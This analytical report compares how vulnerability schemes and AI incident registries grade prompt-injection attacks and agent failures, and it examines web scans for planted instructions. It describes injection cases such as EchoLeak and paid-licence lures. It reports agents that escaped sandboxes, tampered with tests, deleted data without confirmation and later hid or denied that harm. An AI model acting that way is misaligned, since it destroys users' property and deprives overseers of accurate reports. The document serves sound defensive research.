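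The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) helps organizations decide how urgently to act on a flaw. It uses a series of questions instead of a numerical score. One question concerns exploitation, for which CERT/CC's *Exploitation* gives three answers:

- **None** means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept.
- **Public PoC** means there is a public proof of concept or a well-known method of exploitation.
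- **Active** means there is shared, reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit in the wild, with credible public reporting.

CERT/CC lists types of software weakness, including SQL injection, that analysts could mark as Public PoC because the method of exploiting them is well known. The list doesn't include prompt injection, but the same reasoning fits it, since anyone who knows that an assistant reads mail from strangers can hide an instruction in an email and try it. By that reasoning, analysts would almost never be able to mark a prompt-injection flaw as "None".

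Under an earlier version of the SSVC definitions, private evidence of exploitation or widespread hearsay was enough for the middle level. The current version has no such provision, so if a vendor sees attacks on its assistant but publishes nothing, an outside analyst may have to choose "None" or "Public PoC".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw is either on the list or not. US federal civilian agencies must repair the listed flaws by set deadlines. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update.

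CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including those against systems that turn out not to be vulnerable and against honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to detect attackers. It excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, is worded more narrowly and refers to a threat actor using the exploit against public or private organizations.

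These conditions suit conventional software better than agents. CISA defines active exploitation as an actor executing malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. The invented email contains only an English sentence, so an analyst would have to decide whether that counts as code. Brodt and colleagues regard injected prompts as a form of malware, so they would have reason to say it does. The need for a clear remedy is another obstacle, because a vendor may repair an online assistant on its own servers and leave customers nothing to install. A weakness with no clear remedy can't enter the list, however many people exploit it. The absence of an agent attack from CISA's list is therefore poor evidence that nobody has used it.

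The schemes also refer to different times. SSVC describes the present state of exploitation, and CERT/CC says that the measure doesn't predict future attacks. In ATLAS, "realized" refers to something that has happened at least once. If criminals used a technique in 2024 and then abandoned it, "realized" would still be accurate, but an analyst using SSVC would have to ask whether anyone was still using it.

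### AIR's separate fields for disclosure and harm

Kumar and colleagues use two fields in the Agent Incident Registry rather than a single scale. The disclosure class, described earlier, records how an event became public. The second field, "impact_realized", is true only if a real party suffered a real consequence, so it is false for a successful test on a live product unless the test affected someone.

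The two fields are separate because neither can be inferred from the other. A single scale from "research" to "real attack" would rank an attacker's real-world attempt that harmed nobody above a researcher's live-system test that harmed a bystander. It would also have no natural place for a safety failure, which has no attacker.

AIR's team also records its confidence in each source, and prefers accounts from the vendor, the researcher, an advisory, a court or a regulator. If the original source is unavailable, a secondary report can support a record with medium confidence, as in 30 of the 487 cases. Even when confidence is high, Kumar and colleagues note that a quotation establishes that the source made a claim but doesn't validate every detail of it. They didn't reproduce the events.

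### Which levels correspond

The table compares how the five schemes would treat the same evidence. "Possible" in the column for CISA's list means that the flaw would also need a CVE number and a clear remedy.

| Evidence | ATLAS | CVSS 4.0 | SSVC | CISA's list | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack works on a home-made system in a laboratory | Feasible | Usually no product flaw to grade | Usually no product flaw to grade | No | Research demonstration, no harm |
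| An attack works on a shipped product, and the exploit is public | Demonstrated | Proof-of-Concept | Public PoC | No | Research demonstration or responsible disclosure, usually no harm |
| Attack tools are public, but nobody has reported an attack | No separate level | Attacked | Public PoC | No | No separate value |
| A real attacker tries and fails | Unclear | Attacked | Active, if reports are credible | Possible | In the wild, no harm |
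| A real attacker succeeds and harms someone | Realized | Attacked | Active, if reports are credible | Possible | In the wild, harm realized |
| An agent causes harm without an attacker | Outside the scale | Outside the scale | Outside the scale | No | Safety failure, harm realized |

The schemes are most consistent about successful attacks with a victim and much less consistent about failed attempts. CVSS classes a failed attempt as "attacked" although it did no damage. In ATLAS's definition, MITRE requires a threat actor to have "used" the technique in an incident but doesn't say whether the attack must succeed.

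"Realized" is the word most likely to mislead. ATLAS uses it to mean that a threat actor used a technique, while AIR uses it to mean that somebody suffered harm, with or without an attacker. The Replit deletion is realized in AIR's sense, but ATLAS's scale doesn't cover it. A combined count of "realized" entries from both catalogues would have no clear meaning.

### Four hard cases

AIR codes EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated, a code that would change if a victim came forward. The academic paper with "real-world" in its title also calls the attack "zero-click", which is accurate only in that the victim need not click on the hostile email. But Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot retrieved the email while responding to a user, so the attack depended on someone using the assistant.

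On ATLAS's scale, EchoLeak supports a rating of "demonstrated", because researchers made it work on a shipped product. In CVSS, Proof-of-Concept fits if they published enough for others to copy the email. But if a company leaves the metric blank, FIRST's default scores EchoLeak as "attacked", even though it has no known victim.

Unlike EchoLeak, the Freysa contest led to a real transfer of money. Freysa's operators had invited players to try to talk the agent into releasing the money in its wallet, and one player's message got it to do so. Brodt and colleagues reasonably count this as a real financial impact.

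Still, the operators had agreed to let people try. CISA counts exploitation only if the system's owner has not given permission, so an attack within a contest's rules doesn't qualify. In ATLAS's terms, a player who follows those rules resembles a red-team member more than a threat actor, which makes "demonstrated" the better level. AIR's test for harm is harder to apply, because a payment is a real consequence but a prize paid under agreed rules is not obviously a harm. An entry that listed "financial loss: $47,000" without mentioning the operators' permission would mislead readers.

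Freysa is strong evidence that persuasion can defeat a live agent that controls money, but much weaker evidence about what criminals do, because a prize drew people to the contest.

The demonstration that ran code on 16 people's machines is hard to grade because researchers carried it out without the consent of those affected. Kumar and colleagues class it as a research demonstration with realized harm. In ATLAS, it supports "demonstrated" and not "realized", unless the researchers count as threat actors. Running code without the owners' permission fits CISA's description of exploitation if the code counts as malicious, but CISA also excludes security research. CISA's emphasis on whether the actor intends to succeed in exploiting the flaw doesn't help much, because a researcher who runs a live demonstration also wants it to work.

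AIR's treatment is the most informative of these because it lets a reader see both the researchers' motives and that, whatever those motives were, the people whose machines ran the code were affected. But the harm field is only true or false, so, like the record count, it doesn't show how large the harm was.

The fourth case is a malicious web page with no known victim, such as the page that Forcepoint found with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. In AIR's scheme, an attempt in the wild can remain unrealized, which seems to describe this page. It is less clear how ATLAS would classify the page. A threat actor may have written it, but if no agent ever read it, there may have been no incident.

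The page also fits badly into the schemes for grading product flaws, because it may target any agent that can make payments, and there may be no particular flaw to grade. Under CISA's definition, an attempt involves running code against a target system, and a page that nobody has visited hasn't reached one. The evidence of an attempt would be much better if logs recorded an agent reading the page and ignoring the instruction. Investigators also have to establish who wrote the page and why, because a researcher's test page can contain the same text as a criminal's.

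### Memory poisoning as a candidate for "realized"

A good way to test ATLAS's scale is to see whether a technique moves up when new evidence appears, and memory poisoning is a likely candidate. MITRE defines the parent technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, as manipulating the context that an agent's model uses to change the agent's behaviour persistently. The attacker can get the model to store an instruction in its memory, or use earlier messages in a conversation that the model will read again. MITRE added this technique and both forms in the same release as the maturity field.

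PromptRiskDB, a third-party database, lists the parent technique as "demonstrated". AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS*, a secondary account, reports that Microsoft confirmed memory poisoning in the wild in February 2026. If an outsider planted instructions in the memories of real users' assistants, that would be the kind of evidence that "realized" requires, but neither source documents a decision by MITRE to raise the level. AI Era also cautions that its version numbers and technique counts come mainly from a security vendor, not from MITRE's official changelog.

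Several explanations fit the two reports. The database may be out of date, MITRE may grade the memory form separately from its parent, or MITRE may not consider the evidence sufficient. A dated history of each technique's level, with a link to the incident behind every change, would let readers tell these explanations apart. It would also help people study how long attacks take to move from research to criminal use. Without the dates, a rise in the number of realized techniques could mean either that attackers had become more active or that MITRE's staff had caught up with old reports.

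### What a public demonstration proves

If the report is accurate, a public demonstration proves that an attack succeeded at least once against one version of a system in one configuration. That is enough to refute a claim that the system is immune, but it doesn't establish how often the attack works, whether it still works or whether it would work in another company's set-up.

The date of the evidence matters because both the evidence and the system change. In its SSVC guide, CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their answers about exploitation because the situation often changes. The same advice applies to demonstrations on agents. Brodt and colleagues observe that a given jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, although attackers can still get past safety training with other inputs. An old demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to whether the same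 text still works, but a better guide to whether the product still has the same kind of weakness.

The version is harder to record for an agent than for an ordinary program because the agent's software, model and tools may come from different companies, which can change them at different times. A vendor may also replace the model behind an online assistant without changing the assistant's version number. A useful entry would name the product, the model and the date of the test, so that readers can at least check whether the product or model has changed since.

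Researchers also choose the configuration they test. If they switch off an approval step to make testing faster, their success is weak evidence that the attack would work against companies that leave it on. An attack that fails in testing may also work against a company that gives its agent more tools than the researchers' copy had. Incident reports leave similar gaps. For 390 of AIR's 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found no information about how the protective controls performed, so a reader usually can't tell whether a control failed or was never there.

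A vendor's announcement of a patch shows that the vendor changed something. The change may remove the attacker's route, for example by stopping the assistant from loading outside images, or it may only block the wording that the researchers used. A tester who repeats the original attack can catch an obvious failure, but a few unsuccessful attempts don't prove that the patch works. If the attack still succeeded one time in ten and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The tester would need 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%, and the result would apply only to the text she had tried.

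## What the registries and web scans have found

AIR and ROGUE-AI both sort publicly reported agent incidents by whether anyone suffered harm. In both, researchers' demonstrations rarely hurt anyone, and agents did a lot of damage without an attacker. The share of harm attributed to attackers differs between the two collections, partly because their compilers applied different rules. Other researchers have searched the public web for injected instructions. These searches can reveal unreported attacks, but not whether they worked.

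### Realized harm in AIR

Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 184 of AIR's 487 records. The table groups the records by how each event became public. The last two columns cover only the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the consequential step.

| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Generative agent acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
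| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Harm appears in 84% of the in-the-wild records and 95% of the safety failures, but in only 1% of the responsible disclosures and 3% of the research demonstrations. Part of this contrast arises because researchers usually try not to harm anyone when they test an attack, and an agent's mistake is unlikely to make the news unless it breaks something. Harm appears in 38% of all records, but that share depends on how many records of each kind the team collected, so it doesn't measure how often such events cause harm.

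Only 28 records do not fit this pattern. In 18 of them, a real-world attack or attempted attack harmed nobody, and in five, an agent's failure had no real consequence. The other five are the disclosures and demonstrations described earlier that affected real parties, such as the 16 people whose machines ran a researcher's code.

A generative agent took the harmful step in 44 of the 92 harmful records from the wild. In the other 48, the AI system was itself the target or a person acted on its output. Some of the 44 agents may not have been hijacked, because AIR also accepts incidents in which attackers run the agent themselves.

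Of the 92 safety failures, 44 involve physical autonomous machines that don't use generative AI. All but one of these caused harm, so they considerably raise the number of harmful failures, but they provide little evidence about LLM agents. Kumar and colleagues don't break down the kinds of harm by disclosure class, but they mention destructive commands and unrequested publication among the ways safety failures happened.

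### Demonstrations and real harm in ROGUE-AI

Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents for ROGUE-AI and kept 199 as candidates for rebuilding. For each one, a source had to confirm the incident, and an LLM agent had to have chosen an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They left out incidents they could reproduce only by training a model.

| Evidence | Incidents | What happened |
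|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | Data loss in 32 cases, disclosure of data in 10, containment breaches in 10, other harms in 20 |
| Demonstration on a shipped product | 89 | 76 prompt injections, which disclosed data in 44 cases and made unauthorized changes in 27 |
| Vendor evaluation | 28 | Agents misbehaved while a vendor was testing them |
| Threat report | 10 | Attackers ran campaigns against agents |

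Containment breaches, in which an agent gets past the limits meant to confine it, were common in vendors' evaluations. Wang, Alam and colleagues counted 30 incidents in evaluation environments, and in 21 of them the agent pursued its goal by leaving its assigned scope, tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox.

The demonstrations and the real harms have very different causes. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 harms, and 62 of the harms involved no attacker. The most common cause of harm, in 23 cases, was the agent acting on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount. In another 21, the agent did roughly what its user had asked but took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to confirm. Ten agents went beyond their task, and seven broke an explicit instruction.

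These failures often began with routine work. Claude Code ran a command that removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club. A user told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete, but the assistant lost this instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, then deleted more than 200. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, transferred far too much cryptocurrency because of a unit error. Wang, Alam and colleagues value that transfer at $441,000, but the headline of one news story they cite gives $250,000, so even a well-publicized loss can be hard to record in a single field.

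The finding that most of the harm had no attacker is fairly robust to labelling errors. In the relabelling check described earlier, the third model disagreed about the presence of an attacker in only six cases. Even if all six were attacks, 56 cases would still have no attacker. The individual causes are less certain, because the third model chose the same cause in only 55 of the 72 cases.

The count of two prompt injections also depends on a narrow definition. When a malicious tool's description contains hidden instructions, Wang, Alam and colleagues classify the cause as an untrusted component, although the instructions manipulate the model much as instructions hidden in an email would. Only ten of the 72 harms involved an attacker, however, so even the broadest definition could not raise the count above ten.

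More seriously, thefts through prompt injection may be harder to notice than deleted databases, so the near-absence of prompt injection among the known harms is weak evidence that criminals rarely use it.

The number of eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the growth in reports came from agents' own failures, including failures in vendors' tests. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59.

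### Why the two collections disagree

The two most comparable sets are ROGUE-AI's 72 harms in the wild and the 81 harmful AIR records in which a generative agent acted. Attacks in the wild account for 44 of the 81 AIR records (54%), whereas only ten of ROGUE-AI's 72 harms (14%) involved an attacker. The compilers' rules explain at least part of this gap.

| | AIR | ROGUE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2022 to 5 September 2026 | January 2025 to October 2026 |
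| Systems | Generative AI and autonomous physical machines | LLM agents |
| Role of the agent | It acts, is the target, produces output that a person acts on, or undergoes a security test | An action it chose causes harm or achieves an attacker's goal |
| Academic demonstrations | Included | Only on shipped products |
| Agents run by attackers | Included | Excluded |
| Malicious tools and packages | One of eight routes by which an event can begin | A separate cause, with 21 incidents |
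| Labels | A curator, with a second person checking every record | Two language models, with a third settling disagreements |

The exclusion of agents with malicious owners probably matters, because a break-in by a criminal's own coding agent can count as a harmful attack in AIR but not in ROGUE-AI. Wang, Alam and colleagues also keep the ten campaigns from threat reports separate from the 72 harms. If all ten had caused harm, attackers would account for 20 of 82 cases (24%), still less than half of AIR's share.

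The treatment of malicious components may widen the gap further. Suppose a developer installs a poisoned package for an agent, and the package steals passwords as soon as it starts. AIR could record this as an attack through a malicious component, but it might not qualify for ROGUE-AI because the agent didn't choose the harmful action. The theft would be more likely to qualify if the agent had installed the package itself while following a setup guide.

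ROGUE-AI has 62 harms without an attacker, compared with 34 in AIR's comparable group. ROGUE-AI covers more of 2026, when reports of failures without an attacker increased sharply, but it also starts three years later than AIR, which should reduce its count. The difference therefore probably also reflects where each team searched. Kumar and colleagues' 17 channels include many security sources, such as vulnerability advisories and threat intelligence. Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to search the web in six rounds, with the first round divided by areas of agent use.

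A single new source can greatly change the share of attacks in a registry. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas that extracted 547 operational safety failures from 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools. AIR has fewer than 547 records of all kinds, so adding these failures would make attacks a much smaller share of the total.

Labelling probably matters less than these choices about scope, although neither team had two people label all the incidents independently. In AIR, the second reviewer could see the curator's labels. In ROGUE-AI, one author checked a random sample of 30 incidents and agreed with the models' labels for attacker and cause in all 30. Both teams make their lists available, so someone could match them incident by incident to find out how much each factor contributes.

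### Searching the web for injected instructions

A registry depends on someone reporting an event, whereas a search of web pages can find injected instructions before any agent reads them. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports counts from a search of part of the same archive. Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint, also described examples they detected themselves. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), and Sewani presents Forcepoint's findings in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

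| Search | Material | How the team found injections | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Known phrases, then classification by the Gemini model, then human review | Examples in six categories |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus results from two services that scan internet servers | 3,963 phrases, then review of the matches, mostly in groups | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts |
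| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data | Detections sorted by intent and method | 12 cases and 22 techniques |
| Sewani | Live websites | Four phrases, then analysis of each page | Ten injections |

A host is roughly a website. The number of injections can be far higher than the number of hosts because one site may repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

False positives are a problem for all such searches. Articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use, and Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless material of this kind. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 12,075 of their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or 43%. A loose filter might even count Unit 42's article as an injection, because it begins by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and ignore the commands it describes.

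### Who plants the instructions and why

Google sorted most of what it found into six categories, only the last two of which it labelled malicious:

- **Pranks** change how an assistant behaves, for example by telling it to tweet like a bird.
- **Helpful guidance** asks an assistant to add useful context to its summary.
- **Search promotion** tells an assistant to recommend the site's owner over competitors.
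- **Deterrence** tries to keep AI agents away. One site directed them to a page that never finishes loading.
- **Exfiltration** asks an agent to send out data. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some sites asked for IP addresses and credentials by email.
- **Destruction** tells an agent to delete the files on the user's computer.

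Google found only a few exfiltration attempts, and one of its examples was a website author's experiment. It didn't see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It also reproduced a deletion command, which it considered unlikely to work.

Khodayari and colleagues found that website operators had written 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job postings, and only 1.8% came from users' comments. In their full collection of 15,387 injections, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI bots and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts.

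Whether all of these belong in a catalogue of attacks depends on who counts as an attacker. A site owner's notice telling crawlers not to use his articles fits a broad definition of prompt injection, but it serves much the same purpose as robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A catalogue that combined such notices with attempts to steal passwords would have a large total but would be of little use for setting defensive priorities.

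The injections are also rare on the web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or about eight per million. The share of agents' visits that lead to such a page could be higher or lower, depending on which sites agents read.

### How serious the examples are

Unit 42 published more alarming examples than Google. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions meant to make agents buy running shoes, take out a subscription, make a donation or delete a database. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively using indirect prompt injection.

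Unit 42 rated eight of its 12 cases high or critical, but it based severity on what the page's author wanted and how much damage the instruction could do if an agent followed it. A page with the instruction "delete your database" therefore gets a critical rating even if no agent would obey. The 12 cases are probably not typical. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

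Some of the pages may be tests. The instructions on the running-shoe page include a warning that the agent must act immediately to avoid failing a test, which suggests the page was an experiment. Sewani classifies one of Forcepoint's ten examples as an attempt to steal an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service. But the example's text contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a common term in hacking contests for the secret that players have to find. If the page came from a contest, it is poor evidence of criminal activity.

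Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists overlap, so adding 12 and ten would overstate the number of distinct examples. Both include the same website with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. The totals also depend on the unit counted. One of Sewani's examples tells assistants to send users to a particular website and ends with the words "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with that ending on a single host, with 1,262 injections across 359 pages. It may well be the same site, in which case one team recorded one example and the other recorded more than a thousand injections.

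Sewani argues that templates shared between websites suggest organized tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their data, which confirms that people reuse the text. But a website owner can copy a sentence from a blog post without belonging to any organization, and a criminal group is unlikely to write requests for random numbers. Help Net Security compared the reports from Google and Forcepoint and noted that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

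Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't state whether the team adjusted for differences in archive size. The result is reasonable evidence of growing interest in malicious injections, but it can't show how many attackers were involved or whether they had become more successful.

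### What the searches could detect

Google and Khodayari et al. could search far more pages than Unit 42 or Forcepoint could examine closely. But Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Searching for known phrases also misses new wording. A polite request for an assistant to forward a contract, without telling it to ignore anything, might have passed all the phrase filters.

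Unit 42 detected some instructions that a phrase search would probably miss. On the page with the fake discount, a script decoded text after a delay and placed it off-screen. The stored code of such a page might not contain the instruction in readable form. But outsiders can't check how representative Unit 42's monitoring data are, while anyone can search the same Common Crawl archives again.

None of these searches could read a company's support tickets, internal documents or mail, where the invented email attack would arrive. A low count of attacks on the public web therefore doesn't imply that they are rare in mailboxes.

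Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint described the instructions they found on the pages but named no person or organization that suffered harm. Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed case in which the fake advertisement had succeeded against a deployed ad-checking agent. Forcepoint's Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he presents no record of this happening.

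Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 laboratory trials to test whether 13 models would follow instructions injected into web pages. They supplied the pages in four formats. Models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. The figure fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved more of the page's structure. The models' task was to summarize a page, so the results show that some injected text can influence a model, but not that an agent with a payment tool would send money.

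### Campaigns against agents

The web searches show that people have planted hostile instructions. To confirm a successful campaign, investigators would also need evidence that an agent followed the instructions and that a real party suffered a loss. The 44 harmful attacks in AIR in which a generative agent acted and the ten harms in ROGUE-AI that involved an attacker come closer to this standard. Both sets cover more than prompt injection, and some of AIR's cases may be crimes committed with the attacker's own agent.

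One of ROGUE-AI's incidents, a cryptocurrency transfer relayed by xAI's model Grok, appears to be a real attack on an agent that controlled money. The news report that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite describes a trader who used a tweet in Morse code to trick an AI agent into sending billions of tokens from a verified wallet. We can infer little about the loss from the number of tokens, because a single token may be worth a tiny fraction of a cent.

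Attackers can also target agents through malicious skills, packages and tool servers, which a search of web pages for familiar phrases would not normally find. Of ROGUE-AI's 21 incidents with an untrusted component, 17 involved the supply chain of tool servers, skills and extensions, and the other four involved coding agents.

Counts of malicious components also depend on what is counted. If a criminal uploaded 300 poisoned skills under different names, a marketplace that removed them might report 300 skills, while AIR would have one record for the whole campaign.

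After Forcepoint's report, the security company Zscaler described two web campaigns aimed at AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents were more likely to find their pages. They hid instructions off-screen or in metadata, the descriptive information that a page supplies to software. On one page, which imitated the documentation of a Python library, they instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key and gave steps for sending the payment to their cryptocurrency wallet.

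This is better evidence of criminal intent than a joke about birds, because the attackers built a fake site, promoted it and gave agents a way to pay. A user might plausibly let an agent spend three dollars without asking. But even a payment into the wallet would not prove that an agent had made it, because Zscaler found that the same site also tried to deceive human developers. An investigator would need the agent's logs or the buyer's account to know who had paid.

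## Why a count of recorded attacks is not a measure of risk

Readers of the same catalogue may conclude that agents are dangerous to use if they look at the demonstrations, or that the danger is mostly theoretical if they look for confirmed victims.

### Two opposed arguments

The argument for high risk has four steps:

1. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on agents that people actually use.
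2. An attack that works for a researcher would also work for a criminal against ordinary users.
3. Criminals will use attacks that work.
4. Therefore attacks on agents already harm many users, or soon will.

Researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures of flaws make up well over half of AIR's records. The demonstrations are real, but the researcher chooses the configuration, and a criminal would have to find users whose agents meet the same prerequisites. Demonstrations are even weaker evidence of what criminals will do, because a criminal can often get the same data or money in some other way.

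The argument for low risk starts from the victims:

1. Catalogues contain few confirmed victims of attacks on agents.
2. If these attacks had harmed many people, the catalogues would contain many victims.
3. So the attacks have harmed few people.
4. They will stay about as rare as they have been.
5. Therefore the risk is low.

Prompt injection caused only two of the 72 real-world harms in ROGUE-AI. But a low count means few victims only if victims usually notice an attack and tell someone, and cataloguers usually hear about it. Using the count to forecast risk also assumes that agents and attackers won't change much.

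### How an attack becomes a record

We can compare the two arguments by writing the number of successful attacks that a catalogue records in a year as a product:

recorded attacks = exposure × attempts × success × detection × disclosure × discovery.

The table defines the six factors and applies them to two invented attacks. In the first, a hidden line in an email makes an assistant forward a contract. In the second, a malicious skill makes a coding agent delete its user's files. Each percentage applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step.

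| Factor | What it measures | Email theft | File deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Agents whose configuration allows the attack | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Attempts | Average attempts on each exposed agent in a year | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Success | Share of attempts that work | 1% | 10% |
| Detection | Share of successes that anyone notices | 5% | 100% |
| Disclosure | Share of noticed cases that become public | 20% | 50% |
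| Discovery | Share of public cases that the cataloguer finds and accepts | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded attacks | Product of the six factors | 10 | 10 |

The catalogue has ten records of each attack, but there were 2,000 thefts and 40 deletions. The owner of an exposed agent has about a 1 in 500 chance of a theft during the year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deletion. Total losses from the two attacks would be equal only if each deletion cost 50 times as much as each theft.

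Risk depends on the first three factors and on the loss from each successful attack. The other three describe only how well people observe the attacks. A demonstration gives some information about how likely an attack is to succeed in one configuration, but none about how often criminals try it. Treating a short list of victims as proof of safety assumes that the rates of detection, disclosure and discovery are all close to 100%.

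The number of researchers' demonstrations in a catalogue depends on how many people test agents, which products they choose and whether they publish. A popular product could therefore have 30 records and no victims. If reports about a product double in a year, the number of attacks may have doubled, or the number of users or interested journalists may have.

### What AIR's 24% depends on

Of the 336 AIR records in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. To turn this share of records into a rate of harm, we would have to divide the 81 cases by the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they carried out, and AIR has neither figure. The rate would be less than one in a million if the cases came from 100 million agent runs, but nearly one in 1,000 if they came from 100,000. Either rate would also omit unreported cases.

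Kumar and colleagues tested how much the share depends on who publishes:

| Records included | With realized harm | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records in which a generative agent acted | 81 | 336 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 | 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 67 | 166 | 40% |
| Only records with high-confidence sources | 70 | 314 | 22% |

The largest source is Embrace the Red, an independent security research site. It accounts for 75 of the records, none of which involves realized harm. If the site had published twice as many findings of the same kind, the share of records involving realized harm would have fallen to about 20% without any change in what happened to users. If it had published none, the share would have been 31%.

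Kumar and colleagues also calculated how far the share might vary by chance. If every record were independent, the 95% interval would be 20% to 29%. When they resampled all the records from a source together, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. Even this may be too narrow, because records from different sites can come from the same campaign or research team. The interval also describes uncertainty within this collection, not across the whole population of agents.

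None of the four percentages is a corrected version of the others. Removing a prolific researcher's entries reduces that person's influence on the result, but the data still omit thefts that nobody noticed.

### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

AIR's records seem to support the plausible claim that agents do more harm when they act more freely. Kumar and colleagues assign each record one of four levels of autonomy, based on what the agent did in the event. An assistant works during a user's request, and an approval-gated agent needs a person to confirm important steps. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such steps without separate approval, within a task its user set. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously without a person checking each action. Realized harm appears in 8% of records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully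 autonomous agents.

The cells behind these percentages suggest another explanation. Each gives the number of records with harm and the total.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
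| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Seven of the 83 assistant records (8%) come from real-world attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones (56%). At every level of autonomy, real-world attacks and safety failures usually involve harm (78 of 94 overall), while disclosures and demonstrations almost never do. The low percentage of assistant records that involve harm therefore mostly reflects how many researchers tested assistants.

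We can test how much the mix matters by giving every level of autonomy the same mix as all 336 records, while keeping the harm rates in its own column. The shares become 23% for assistants, 28% for approval-gated agents, 22% for semi-autonomous agents and 32% for fully autonomous ones, so they no longer rise steadily with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for all 487 records and also found no steady rise, with shares of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% for the same four levels.

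The remaining differences depend on very few cases. The approval-gated figure is based on one attack and one safety failure. Only one of the six demonstrations on fully autonomous agents involved harm, in which a researcher's code ran on 16 people's machines. That record raises the adjusted share for fully autonomous agents by about four percentage points.

Agents that act without approval may still make more mistakes that reach the news. Autonomy would then be one reason for the larger number of safety failures, and the adjustment would hide part of a real effect. Testing this would require knowing how many agents operate at each level of autonomy, or comparing similar agents on the same tasks with and without approval. AIR includes neither, so it can't be used to determine whether autonomy increases harm.

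### Why catalogues miss victims

Data loss may be the most common real-world harm in ROGUE-AI partly because victims notice a deletion more easily than a theft.

Users may not learn about harm from the agent's own account. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents as tests, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of 49. These sessions were simulated, and a real user might notice missing files anyway, but would have less reason to check whether the agent had leaked one.

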